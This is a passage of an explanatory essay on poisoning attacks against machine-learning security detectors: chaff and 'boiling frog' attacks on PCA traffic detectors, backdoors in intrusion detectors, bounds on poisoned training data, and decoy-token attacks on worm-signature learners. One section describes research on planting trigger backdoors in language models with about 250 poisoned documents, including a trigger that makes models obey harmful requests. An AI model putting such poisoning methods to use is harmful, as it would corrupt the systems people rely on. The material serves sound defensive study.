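The attacker in these experiments controls either a router or customers' machines connected to it, at the site where his traffic enters the backbone. He can add traffic, but he cannot delay or discard other people's traffic or falsify the operator's measurements. The training data has no labels for him to change.

In the 2009 experiments, Rubinstein and colleagues trained the detector on one poisoned week of Abilene traffic and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood in each of the 144 possible flows at each of the 2,016 time intervals, for a total of 290,304 attacks. They chose two weeks in which the unpoisoned detector missed the fewest attacks, so an unusually difficult week does not explain its failures after poisoning.

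The researchers compared attackers with different knowledge. One knows nothing about the network's traffic and sends chaff at random. Another can see the current traffic on his own entry link, which is enough to use Add-More-If-Bigger. The third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can send chaff anywhere. The researchers call this attacker unrealistic and include him to find the limits of the method. His best strategy was still to send all his chaff along the target flow.

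| Attacker | Average extra traffic on the poisoned links | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4% |
| Sees his own entry link | 4% | 8% |
| Sees his own entry link | 10% | 24% |
| Knows all traffic, present and future | 10% | 38% |
| Knows all traffic, present and future | 30% | about 90% |

The first three rows come from the 2008 abstract and the last two from the 2009 paper. The two results for 10% chaff describe different attackers, so they need not conflict. The starting points agree, since the 2009 paper describes 38% as a tenfold increase.

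An attacker who adds 10% to a link's traffic supplies about 9% of the new total. But a link carries many flows, so that 10% can make the target flow several times larger. The operator would overlook that growth only because this detector works from link totals.

Poisoning also made the detector worse at telling attacks from ordinary traffic, whatever alarm threshold the operator chose. With moderate amounts of chaff, its performance approached that of random guessing.

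The detector had weaknesses before anyone poisoned it. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues found in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection* that it was difficult to tune on two real backbones, one of them Abilene. Nelson found that the flows between Chicago and Los Angeles consistently left small residuals, so an attacker there had a good chance of escaping notice without sending any chaff. Some of the attack's success may therefore be due to weaknesses in this particular method.

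### The boiling frog attack

An attacker who sends too much chaff at once risks setting off the alarm, in which case the operator removes those measurements before retraining. The boiling frog attack avoids this by starting small. In the first week the chaff is slight enough to pass as normal, and the retrained model tolerates a little more variation along the target flow. The attacker can therefore send more chaff the next week. After several rounds the detector accepts traffic that the original would have flagged. Rubinstein and colleagues named the method after the folk tale about a frog that stays in slowly heated water.

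In the 2008 abstract, Rubinstein and colleagues report a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks in which volume grew by 5% a week. If this refers to the total volume on the links, they would carry about 16% more traffic by the end. Nelson instead applies weekly growth factors of 1.01, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.15 to the size of the poisoning itself, so the final volume depends on how much chaff the attacker starts with. In both descriptions, growth of 5% or more a week greatly increases the number of missed attacks within a few weeks. Slower growth takes many weeks but is harder to notice.

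According to the fuller paper, the 50% figure for the boiling frog attack comes from simulated traffic. A reader could easily take it for a measurement on real traffic, because the abstract gives it directly after the Abilene results. The group had six months of Abilene data, but the traffic changed so much that the unpoisoned detector did not work reliably from one week to the next. They therefore built artificial weeks from the daily and weekly cycles of one real week, adding random noise and occasional bursts.

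The researchers defend their simulation by arguing that steady traffic is an easy case, so a detector that fails there has a serious flaw. That is fair, and it makes the principle convincing, but the simulation is weaker evidence of how many weeks an attacker would need on a real network. Natural drift in the traffic could hide his chaff, since the researchers note that a learner cannot distinguish harmless drift from poisoning. But drift could also undo his work, because each new model reflects whatever else changed that week.

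### ANTIDOTE

The attack succeeds because a few extreme measurements can have a large effect on a variance. The defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. This is the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = 1.486 × median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

The readings 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 1.6 and a MAD of 1.5. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 40, but the MAD stays at 1.5. The MAD includes a factor of 1.486 so that the two measures agree on normally distributed (bell-shaped) data.

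Rubinstein and colleagues look for the directions in which traffic has the largest MAD. No efficient exact method exists, so they adapt an approximate one called PCA-GRID. It starts with one direction, tilts it by various angles towards each of the 54 links in turn, and keeps whichever direction has the largest MAD. It then repeats the search over a narrower range of angles. They also replace the average row, μ, with a kind of median, since chaff can shift an average.

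The alarm threshold also had to change. The original formula assumes that residuals follow a normal distribution, but the observed residuals included many more large values than that distribution would produce. With PCA-GRID, the old formula set the threshold far too low and would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. ANTIDOTE fits a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large residuals, and uses medians to fit it so that a few poisoned measurements cannot move the threshold much.

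On clean data the two detectors performed about equally well. When the attacker used Add-More-If-Bigger to add 10% chaff, the original detector became much worse at separating attacks from normal traffic, while ANTIDOTE became only slightly worse. Nelson reports that this protection extended to nearly all of the 144 flows. ANTIDOTE also rejected a larger share of the poisoned training data. This should slow a boiling frog attack, which depends on each week's chaff entering the next training set.

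The defence assumes that most of the data is clean. In the example with five readings, an attacker who controls three of them can set the median to any value he likes. (The share of the data an opponent must write to defeat other learning methods has to be calculated separately.) The assumption is reasonable for a backbone, because one attacker is unlikely to dominate a national network's traffic. Add-More-If-Bigger also leaves the quieter intervals untouched, so the median is computed from plenty of clean measurements. But the researchers designed their chaff to defeat ordinary PCA. An attacker who knew that the operator used medians would presumably try to spread his chaff over more intervals, and we can't tell from these results how well that would work.

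### Harder to poison: models of physical plants

PCA can represent only straight-line relationships between measurements. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tried gradual poisoning on a more flexible detector for industrial control systems, the computers that run facilities such as power stations and water treatment plants. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a series of sensor readings into a short code and then tries to reconstruct the readings from it. It learns to reconstruct normal readings well, so a large reconstruction error signals an anomaly.

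The attacker wants to falsify a sensor's readings without raising an alarm. For example, he might report a low water level while the tank is full, so that the plant keeps pumping until the tank overflows. To prepare, he sends false readings that raise no alarm and therefore enter the data for the next retraining. He controls the sensor's signal and knows the model's internal settings, training method and retraining schedule. As in the Abilene experiments, the attack does not involve labels.

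Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two programs to generate the false readings. One used interpolation, and the other worked backwards through the training calculation to estimate how each change in the poison would alter the finished model. On artificial data, both could make the detector miss an attack, but only for a few attack types and sizes. On SWaT, a widely used set of recordings from a water treatment testbed, the detector resisted poisoning for all ten relevant attacks.

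An attacker with this much knowledge should have had a good chance, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the detector is hard to poison. It doesn't prove that the detector is immune, because there may be better poison that neither program found. The physics of the plant probably explains part of the difference. A tank's level depends on its pumps and valves, so a false reading has to agree with many other readings. In this set-up, the controller also receives the false value and acts on it, which changes the plant and may expose the deception. Network traffic has far fewer such constraints, and anyone can send more of it for any reason.

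### Poisoning detectors that learn from labels

Three 2026 studies of detectors trained on labelled examples of attacks and harmless traffic report more dramatic results than the chaff experiments. But two of them assume the attacker can change labels, and the third is unclear about this.

In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that an operator updates whenever new types of attack appear. If the operator trains it only on the new examples, it loses what it learned from the old ones. A common remedy is a replay buffer, a small store of earlier examples that the operator mixes into every update. On a public collection of traffic divided into four stages, accuracy was 0.9994 with the buffer and 0.0052 when the operator trained on each stage in turn without it.

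The researchers then poisoned the buffer. When they switched the labels on stored examples, accuracy fell from 0.9995 to 0.0053 "at a 1% budget". This probably means that the buffer held 1% of the training data, not that 1% of the labels were wrong, because Ariffin and colleagues use "budget" elsewhere for the size of the buffer. Accuracy was almost identical without a buffer, which suggests that the poisoned buffer had stopped preserving anything useful.

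The second attack planted a backdoor by adding a particular pattern of packet timing to stored examples and giving those examples the label the attacker wanted. The detector then misclassified 95% to 100% of traffic with that pattern as the attacker intended, while its overall accuracy stayed above 0.97. An outsider can easily produce the timing pattern, because he decides when to send his packets. But to alter examples in the defender's own store, he would have to break into the defender's systems or get help from an insider.

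Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report the smallest amounts of poison. They say that modifying 0.001% of the training data, or 10 examples per million, is enough for an effective backdoor that makes attacks look harmless. Their detailed results for password-guessing attacks are weaker at that level. The backdoor worked 28% of the time with 0.001% poison, 79% with 0.002% and 100% with 0.005%, which is still only 50 examples per million. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed at about 0.97. The backdoor worked best with timing features, such as the total time between packets, and some pairs of features worked with even less poison than single features.

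Spelter and colleagues assume an attacker with limited control over the training data and no access to the model's internals, but they do not say whether he also changes labels. An attacker who changes labels needs access to the training set, while one who does not could in principle send fifty unusual but harmless connections and wait for the operator to collect them. Until someone settles the question, the result is a warning about how little poison it takes to corrupt a neural network, but only weak evidence that an outsider could deliver it.

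They also tested a way to find and remove the backdoor. The defender trains a second model on a small set of examples that the opponent is unlikely to have influenced, then compares how the two models respond when each feature changes. In one test the poisoned feature stood out. In another it ranked second, behind an unpoisoned feature. To remove the backdoor, the defender can switch off the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the trigger and retrain the rest on clean data. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less at four of the five poisoning levels they list, but the backdoor still worked 26% of the time at the level where it had first become fully reliable.

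In the attack studied in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the attacker must both insert a trigger into malicious training examples and change their label to harmless. The trigger in the experiments is a value in the packet header called time-to-live, which limits how many routers a packet may pass through and can be set by any sender. To get the label changed, the attacker might upload a poisoned dataset to a public site, imitate the site that hosts a genuine one, or bribe a company that labels data. The paper, whose lead author works at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, also discusses what backdoors could mean for military networks.

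These studies all insert poison into finished public datasets. None of them sends traffic to a working detector to see what label it receives, although getting poison labeled as normal is the step that would stop most outsiders. Høyheim and colleagues mention one way past this step that requires no break-in or bribe. A trigger may already be present in the data that a military network's sensors collect, and the people who clean and label that data may mistake examples containing it for harmless traffic.

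## How much of the training data must the opponent write?

The Abilene experiments measured the damage from particular amounts of chaff on one network, but not the most damage an attacker could do with a given share of the training data. That maximum can be calculated only for very simple detectors. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) analyzes one of the simplest in use, which averages its training data and flags anything too far from that average.

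### Dragging an average

Each item is a point x whose coordinates are its features, and the centre c is the average of the n training items. The detector flags x if its distance from c exceeds a fixed radius r that the operator sets by hand. The detector recalculates c whenever it accepts a new item, but does not learn from items it flags.

The attacker wants the detector to accept an item A that lies outside its radius r. He knows the detector and its data, and he can send new items but cannot alter old ones. An item outside the radius would have no effect on the centre, so his best choice is an item on the edge, on the side facing A. This pulls the centre a little towards A, and the edge moves with it, so he can place his next item slightly further out. He continues until A falls inside. The displacement D is the distance the centre has moved towards A, in units of r. At D = 1 the centre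 has reached the original edge.

Suppose the detector keeps every item it has ever accepted. After i attack items it averages n + i items, and another one at distance r moves that average by about r/(n + i). The steps shrink as the collection grows, and adding them up gives

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) items, a number that grows exponentially with the displacement D. Nelson and Joseph had already shown this in 2006.

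Now suppose the detector has a fixed training window, so that every new item replaces an old one. The version that is easiest to analyse stores only the centre and moves it 1/n of the way towards each new item. Every attack item then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before it:

D = i/n

With n = 1,000, the two formulas give these costs:

| Displacement | Attack items if the detector keeps everything | Attack items with a window of 1,000 |
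|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 200 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,400 | 5,000 |

Keeping everything is strong protection against an attack that lies far outside the radius, and almost none against one that lies just beyond it.

Unlimited memory also makes the detector slow to adapt. A detector that has averaged a million items gives the next one a weight of about one in a million, whoever wrote it. If ordinary traffic changes, the centre needs another million items to get halfway to the new average, even if the detector accepts all of them. A 1,000-item window that drops its oldest items has moved completely after 1,000 new ones. Kloft and Laskov conclude that unlimited memory defeats the purpose of retraining, and suggest a large window as a compromise. But window size alone can't slow an attacker without also slowing the detector's response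 to ordinary traffic. With n = 10,000, every figure in the right-hand column is ten times as large, and the detector takes ten times as long to follow a change in ordinary traffic.

Choosing more carefully which item to drop does not solve the problem either. Dropping the oldest item or a random one still lets the attacker advance at a steady rate. Dropping the old item most similar to the new one should better preserve the variety of the original data, but the centre still moved at a steady rate when Kloft and Laskov simulated this rule with a window of 100 items, 500 attack items, and between 2 and 100 features. With few features it moved about as slowly as in a detector that keeps everything, but with 100 features it moved faster than under the simple window rule. When items have many features, even the nearest old item is usually far away, so the attacker can replace an item that lies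 well behind his new one.

### When other people write the rest

In these calculations the attacker writes everything that arrives. Suppose instead that he writes a share ν and that the honest items average out at the original centre. Each attack item pushes the centre forward by r/n. Each honest item pulls it back by D·r/n on average, because the further the centre has moved, the further behind it the honest traffic lies. The expected change in D per item is therefore

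[ν − (1 − ν)D] / n

This is zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). The expected displacement climbs towards that value and never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. Kloft and Laskov give the whole curve, with i now counting honest and hostile items together:

E(D) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)^i] · ν/(1 − ν)

| Attacker's share (ν) | Limit on expected displacement |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 |
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
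| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

With a window of 1,000 items, 5% of them written by the opponent, the centre moves 94% of the maximum distance within 3,000 items and then hardly moves. Kloft and Laskov simulated half a million items with the same share and a window of 100,000, and the centre followed the formula closely. The formula describes the average, and individual runs vary around it, especially when the window is small.

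It also assumes that every arriving item has the same chance of being hostile, but a real attacker can choose when to send his. If a year brings 26,000 items and he writes 5% of them, he has 1,300 to send. Sent in a row, they would move a window of 1,000 by 1.3 radii instead of 0.05. To apply the limit, an operator therefore has to know the attacker's share of the training window, and a yearly average may be badly misleading.

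### A brake on learning

For simplicity, this limit assumes that the detector learns from every honest item, including those left outside the radius as the centre moves. A real detector would flag those items and not learn from them, so they would no longer pull the centre back. The attacker would then supply a larger share of the training data, and the centre would move faster.

An attacker who writes more than half of the data can move the centre of such a detector without limit. Each attack item pushes the centre forward by r/n, and an honest item can pull it back by at most r/n, because the detector accepts only items within r of the centre. Since there are more attack items than honest ones, the centre on average keeps moving in the attacker's direction. The limits of 3 and 9 in the table apply only to a detector that keeps learning from items it has flagged.

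Kloft and Laskov's remedy is a brake. The operator monitors how often the detector flags honest items. If this false positive rate exceeds a level α, the detector stops learning and the operator restores a safe earlier model. The limit becomes

E(D) ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For a share of 5%, the limit is 0.053 when α is zero, 0.058 when α is 0.5%, and 0.080 when α is 2.5%. The brake keeps the original limit nearly correct for a detector that ignores what it flags, but does not lower that limit.

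When the opponent writes a large share of the training data, the formula understates the brake's effect. At ν = 90% and α = 0.5%, it still allows a displacement of about 9. But the honest items all lay within r of the old centre, so the detector flags every one of them once the centre has moved more than 2r. A working brake would have stopped the learning long before that.

The difficulty is knowing which flagged items are honest. In their experiment, Kloft and Laskov measured the false positive rate on 500 held-out honest requests, so with α at 0.5% the third false alarm would trigger the brake. For practical use, they suggest storing new data for, say, 24 hours and using it to estimate the rate before the detector learns from it. That data may also contain the attacker's items, and they do not explain how the operator would tell those from honest ones.

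The bounds also assume that the detector starts from clean data and that its radius stays fixed, because an attacker could poison a learned radius too. Honest items must be independent of one another and keep their original average, even though detectors are retrained because honest traffic changes. The version with the brake also requires honest items to spread symmetrically along the line towards A, so that restoring the old model does not itself help the attacker. On the other hand, the attacker assumed in the bounds is stronger than a real one, because he always knows the current model and can produce an item at any point.

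### The test on web requests

Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of web requests at a Fraunhofer research institute and randomly chose 2,950 of the 145,069 as their normal data. Their 69 attacks, from 20 classes, came from Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems. The detector's features were the three-byte sequences in each request.

In one test the attacker had full control of the incoming data. The detector held 250 requests and always dropped the one most similar to the new arrival. For each class of attack, Kloft and Laskov generated poison until the detector accepted the attack. They had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the original number of requests, or roughly 5 to 88. The detector's centre moved about half as fast as the formula for a simple window predicts.

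The loss of speed probably comes from how hard the poison is to write. The ideal attack item is a point in a mathematical space that may not correspond to any string of bytes. Kloft and Laskov approximated it by joining pieces of existing requests, which can make the poison long and conspicuous. An attacker can put these pieces in a part of the request that the server ignores.

The paper also reports the share of the training data an attacker would need to write if honest requests kept arriving. Solving D = ν/(1 − ν) for that share gives ν = D/(1 + D), where D is the distance in radii from the edge of the normal region to the attack. The nearest class of attack, an exploit against a mail server's administration page, was 0.058 radii beyond the edge and needed a share of 5.5%. The farthest, against Microsoft's web server, was 0.179 radii beyond it and needed 15.2%. Fifteen of the 20 classes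 needed more than 13%.

Simulated attacks agreed well with these figures. The attack on the mail server failed when the attacker's share of the training data was 4.5% and succeeded at 6%, while the attack on Microsoft's server failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. (The paper's text gives the 4.5% as 0.45, but its plot shows 0.045.) Kloft and Laskov checked only these two attacks this way, both on the same traffic.

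They point out that supplying 5% or more of the requests to a busy site would be expensive. But the attacker always needs to move the centre less than a fifth of the radius, because this detector barely distinguishes a request that carries an exploit from any other request. The first row of the cost table shows that, at that distance, a detector that kept all its data would be hardly any safer than one with a window.

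### A limit for every learning method

A cleverer detector might tolerate a larger share, but only up to a point. In 1993 Kearns and Li proved a limit that applies to any learning method, however much data and computing time it has. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, an adversary replaces a share ν of the training examples with whatever he likes. He knows the correct rule and everything about the learner. The learner has to find a rule with an error rate below ε on both classes, whatever the honest data look like. Kearns and Li showed that it cannot guarantee this unless

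ν < ε/(1 + ε)

For an error rate of 10%, the adversary's share must be below 9.1%.

An invented example illustrates the proof. A filter trains on 2,000 honest messages, 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate. In each class, 900 are easy to recognise. The other 100 spam messages contain the word "voucher", and the other 100 legitimate messages contain "invoice". The adversary adds 100 "invoice" messages labelled as spam and 100 "voucher" messages labelled as legitimate.

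Each word now appears equally often under both labels. The training set would look the same if "invoice" had been the true sign of spam and the adversary had faked the opposite messages. The data therefore cannot show which word indicates spam, and a filter that uses the wrong one misclassifies a tenth of each class. More data would not help, because the fakes would increase in proportion. The adversary wrote 200 of the 2,200 messages, or 9.1%.

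Rearranged, the formula means that no learner can guarantee an error rate below ν/(1 − ν). The same expression limits the displacement of the centre, for a similar reason, since in both cases the attacker's examples have to balance honest ones. But Kloft and Laskov give an upper bound on the harm to one particular detector, while Kearns and Li give a lower bound on the worst-case harm to any learner. A particular learner can do far worse than that lower bound. At 1% poison the bound is about 1%, but SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

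Some methods stay fairly close to it. Kearns and Li show that, for many simple kinds of rule, a learner can achieve error rate ε as long as the adversary's share of the training data is below ε/4 and the learner picks a rule that disagrees with as few training examples as possible. Finding such a rule may take impractically long.

A learner that sees only members of one class tolerates much less poisoned data. Kearns and Li study rules under which an item belongs to the class if it has all of certain features, chosen from n possible ones. They prove that such a learner can tolerate an opponent writing less than ε/(n − 1) of its training data, where ε is the accepted error rate. With 101 features and an error rate of 10%, that is 0.1%. This limit allows for the worst possible data, which helps to explain why it is so much stricter than the shares that Kloft and Laskov calculated for real web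 traffic.

Later work has kept the general limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that as the adversary's share approaches this limit, the number of examples needed grows at least with the inverse square of the remaining gap. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still treats the adversary's share as essentially the lowest error rate that any learner can guarantee. The paper contrasts this with labels that flip at random, where many methods can learn to high accuracy even when almost half the labels are wrong.

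### Two hundred and fifty documents

The percentage of training data an attacker controls is a poor guide to whether some attacks on large language models will succeed. These models first learn from a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor during this stage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

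Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size tested with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion.

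Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They continued training an existing model on data that was 0.1% to 5% poison. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, whatever their share of the data. Further training on clean data alone gradually weakened the backdoor, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poison.

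In their last experiments, which are closer to retraining a working classifier, they fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller set of examples) to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples required.

This is strong evidence that a fixed number of examples can be enough, but the figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complicated behaviour would require more poisoned examples. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant.

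### Share and count

Whether the attacker's share of the training data or his number of examples matters depends on how many honest examples counteract his. When he tries to move the centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector, every honest item pulls it back, so he needs proportionally more poison at a busier site. If he plants a trigger phrase that nobody else uses, adding honest examples does little to correct what the model learns about it, because none of them contain the phrase.

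Under SpamBayes's formula, raising the common word's score to 0.5 took 500 attack messages in the earlier example, with a training set of 10,000 messages. With a training set of a million, it would take 50,000. But for a made-up word that appears nowhere else, nine attack messages raise the score to 0.95 in either set.

In both cases, then, the attacker needs a large share only of the examples that bear on his target. If he alone uses the trigger, he already writes all of those examples and only has to repeat it often enough for the model to learn it. This probably also explains why 50 examples per million could plant a reliable backdoor in a network detector. By contrast, when Li and colleagues reported random harmless tweets as spam, their filter's false positive rate jumped only once the poison made up half of the spam examples.

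The explanation fits neural networks less exactly than word counts, because every example adjusts many of the same parameters. Training on clean examples weakened the language-switching backdoor even though those examples did not directly contradict the trigger. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples, since each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into the same update.

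Keeping the attacker's share of the training data far below Kearns and Li's limit does not show that a classifier is safe from such attacks. The limit concerns the average error rate on ordinary items, and errors on a trigger that occurs in one message in a million can hardly change that average.

However, the attacker controlled both the trigger and the model's response in the 250 documents. A language model learns to continue text, so whoever writes a document supplies both. The poisoned examples in the fine-tuning tests also included the answers the attacker wanted. An attacker usually cannot choose a classifier's labels, so if he wants it to ignore messages with his trigger, adding 250 of them to the training set gains him nothing if they are all labelled "relevant".

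## What happens when the opponent writes every example of what the model must recognise?

Limits based on the attacker's share of the training examples assume that honest examples counteract his. In the mid-2000s, researchers built programs that learned to recognise computer worms, which are programs that spread by exploiting a flaw in the software on other machines. The learner needs samples of the worm and samples of innocent traffic. Other people write most of the innocent traffic, but the worm's author writes every genuine sample of the worm, so the honest examples are all of innocent traffic.

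### Learning a worm's signature

A signature is a pattern of bytes that identifies a worm. Network equipment can block any connection containing that pattern. In the early 2000s, analysts wrote signatures by hand, which took hours or longer, enough time for a fast worm to infect many of its potential victims. *Autograph* (Kim and Karp, 2004) described a system that wrote signatures automatically.

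Autograph looks for outside computers with several failed connections, because a worm that tries addresses at random often picks ones that no machine uses. It puts whatever those computers send afterwards into a pool of suspicious traffic. It then cuts the content of each connection in the pool into blocks and counts how many connections contain each block. The most common block becomes a signature. Autograph sets aside the connections that this signature matches and repeats the count on the rest, until its signatures cover a chosen fraction of the pool. To protect innocent traffic, an administrator can list strings that must never become signatures, such as the opening line of a routine web request.

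On one day of web traffic from a research institute in Berkeley, about 5% of the suspicious pool was harmless. When Kim and Karp set Autograph's signatures to cover between 90% and 94.8% of the pool, they caught every known worm in that day's traffic with no false positives, but these worms sent much the same bytes each time.

A polymorphic worm changes its content with every copy, for instance by encrypting its main program differently. But some bytes must stay the same for the worm to exploit its target's flaw. These may come in fragments only two or three bytes long, too short to serve as signatures on their own. *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005) therefore built signatures from several separate fragments, or tokens. It also compared the suspicious pool with a pool of innocent traffic to find combinations common in the first and rare in the second.

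Polygraph's simplest signature, the conjunction, lists the tokens that appear in every suspicious sample and blocks any request that contains all of them. Its Bayes signature scores tokens much as SpamBayes does and blocks any request whose combined score passes a threshold.

### Decoys inside genuine worms

A year later the same three researchers attacked their own system in *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006). They gave the defender a great advantage by assuming that every label is correct. A defender can achieve this for worms by running a server under close monitoring and checking whether a request takes control of it, so that only genuine worms enter the suspicious pool. The attacker can still add useless tokens, which the researchers call red herrings, to his worms.

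In this invented example, the exploit needs the token KEY. The other four tokens are decoys that do nothing, and the attacker leaves one of them out of each worm.

| Worm | KEY | amber | birch | cedar | delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The learner trains on the first three worms. KEY and "amber" appear in all three, so the signature blocks requests that contain both, and the fourth worm gets through because it lacks "amber". Every training example is a real worm with the right label, but the labels don't help because they identify the whole request as a worm without showing which part does the damage.

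Once the learner has seen the fourth worm it drops "amber", and the attack is over. Real attackers can use many more decoys. Suppose that there are α of them and that each worm contains each decoy with probability p. After s samples, about α·pˢ decoys have appeared in every one and are still in the signature. A new worm contains all of those with probability p raised to that number, so the proportion of worms that the signature misses is

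F = 1 − p^(α·pˢ)

With 400 decoys, the formula gives these miss rates:

| Worm samples seen | p = 0.9 | p = 0.995 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% | 85% | 33% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 70% | 30% |
| 500 | 0% | 15% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 1% | 14% |

A low p ruins the first signatures, but the learner soon recovers. Raising p reduces the initial damage but makes it last much longer. The attacker does best with p = e^(−1/s), where s is the number of samples he expects the defender to have at the moment that matters most to him.

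Newsome and colleagues checked the formula with a real exploit for a web server. The exploit already contained 800 bytes of padding, which they replaced with 400 decoys of two bytes each, so the worm stayed the same size. The measured miss rates agreed with the formula.

A more aggressive attacker puts every decoy in every worm and waits for the defender to produce a signature. He then leaves out one decoy, and the signature misses all his worms until the defender catches a new sample and updates it. After each update he leaves out another decoy, so with 400 decoys he can make 400 signatures useless. He has to find out when a new signature appears, but finding out late does him little harm.

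The delay matters because a worm keeps spreading while the defender learns. Newsome and colleagues modelled a worm that could infect a million vulnerable machines and a defender who monitors 1,000 addresses. For each sample that reaches the defender, the worm also reaches about 1,000 vulnerable machines, or 0.1% of the total. If five samples are enough for a correct signature, the worm infects 0.5% of the machines. It infects 33% if the attacker drops 400 decoys one at a time, and 30.5% with random decoys at p = 0.999. These figures come from a simulation that favours the defender by assuming every new signature reaches the whole internet instantly.

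The researchers also assume that the learner keeps all its old samples. If it trained only on the latest ones, it would lose the evidence that a worm need not contain "amber", and the attacker could reuse that decoy and repeat the attack forever.

### Innocent requests that score higher than the worm

These decoys do not work against Polygraph's Bayes signature. Its threshold depends on the scores of innocent requests, and decoys that never appear in innocent traffic raise only the worm's own score. So the attacker chooses decoys that do appear in innocent traffic, and the learner then gives higher scores to innocent requests that contain them.

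Suppose now that "amber", "birch", "cedar" and "delta" appear in 2% of innocent requests, always together, perhaps because one web browser sends all four. The attacker puts KEY and two of the four words, chosen at random, into each worm.

| | KEY | Each decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of worm samples containing it | 100% | 50% |
| Share of innocent requests containing it | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score (first line divided by second) | 200 | 25 |

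The learner multiplies the scores of the tokens it finds. Every worm scores 200 × 25 × 25, or 125,000. An innocent request from that browser contains all four decoys and scores 25⁴, or 390,625. Any threshold low enough to catch the worms also blocks the browser's users. Polygraph sets its threshold to keep false positives below a chosen limit, so with a 1% limit it misses every worm. Collecting more samples doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

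In general, let q be the frequency of each decoy in innocent traffic, β the fraction of the decoys in each worm, and w the frequency of the genuine token in innocent traffic. The attack works, provided that q is below β, when

(β/q)^(α(1 − β)) ≥ 1/w

With ten decoys, three of them in each worm, and q at 5%, the left side is about 280,000, so the attack would succeed even if the genuine token appeared in only one innocent request in 280,000.

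The attacker has to guess how common his decoys are in traffic he cannot see, though the formula leaves him plenty of room for error. He can also create the right frequency himself. Polygraph's designers had suggested using old traffic for the innocent pool, since it could not contain a worm written later. Newsome and colleagues point out that a patient attacker can send harmless requests containing his decoys long before he has a flaw to exploit. When he releases the worm, the defender's old, supposedly clean traffic already contains the decoys.

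### Mistakes that no learner can avoid

The red herring attacks exploit particular algorithms, so a better algorithm might have resisted them. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved lower bounds on the number of mistakes an adversary can force on any learner that works by extracting patterns. The bounds also apply to future algorithms that make the same assumptions.

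To see how such a bound arises, suppose one genuine token and seven decoys have appeared together in every worm so far, and all eight are equally rare in innocent traffic. The next request contains four of the eight. The genuine token could be in either half, so the learner may stop something harmless if it blocks the request and miss a worm if it doesn't. Finding out which was right rules out only half of the candidates, so the learner can be wrong three times, which is log₂ 8, before it knows the token. If the exploit needs n tokens and each is hidden among r candidates, the same argument gives n·log₂ r mistakes.

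The argument holds only if the attacker can produce decoys that the learner cannot distinguish from the genuine token. Where such decoys are scarce, r is small and so is the bound. The bound also describes the worst case, since which token is genuine depends on the flaw in the software rather than on the attacker. A learner that guesses at random would be wrong about half as often on average.

For one genuine token among 400 decoys, the bound is eight mistakes, compared with the 400 useless signatures above. Most of the difference arises because Polygraph's conjunction learner avoids blocking innocent traffic by requiring every token it has not yet ruled out, which lets the attacker remove them one at a time. A learner that sometimes risks a false positive can eliminate many candidates at once. Newsome and colleagues suggested investigating Winnow, an older algorithm whose worst-case number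 of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. At the infection rate in their simulation, less than 1% of the vulnerable machines would be infected after eight missed worms. But some of Winnow's mistakes would be blocked innocent requests, and it could learn from those only if the defender noticed them.

### Fake worms beside real ones

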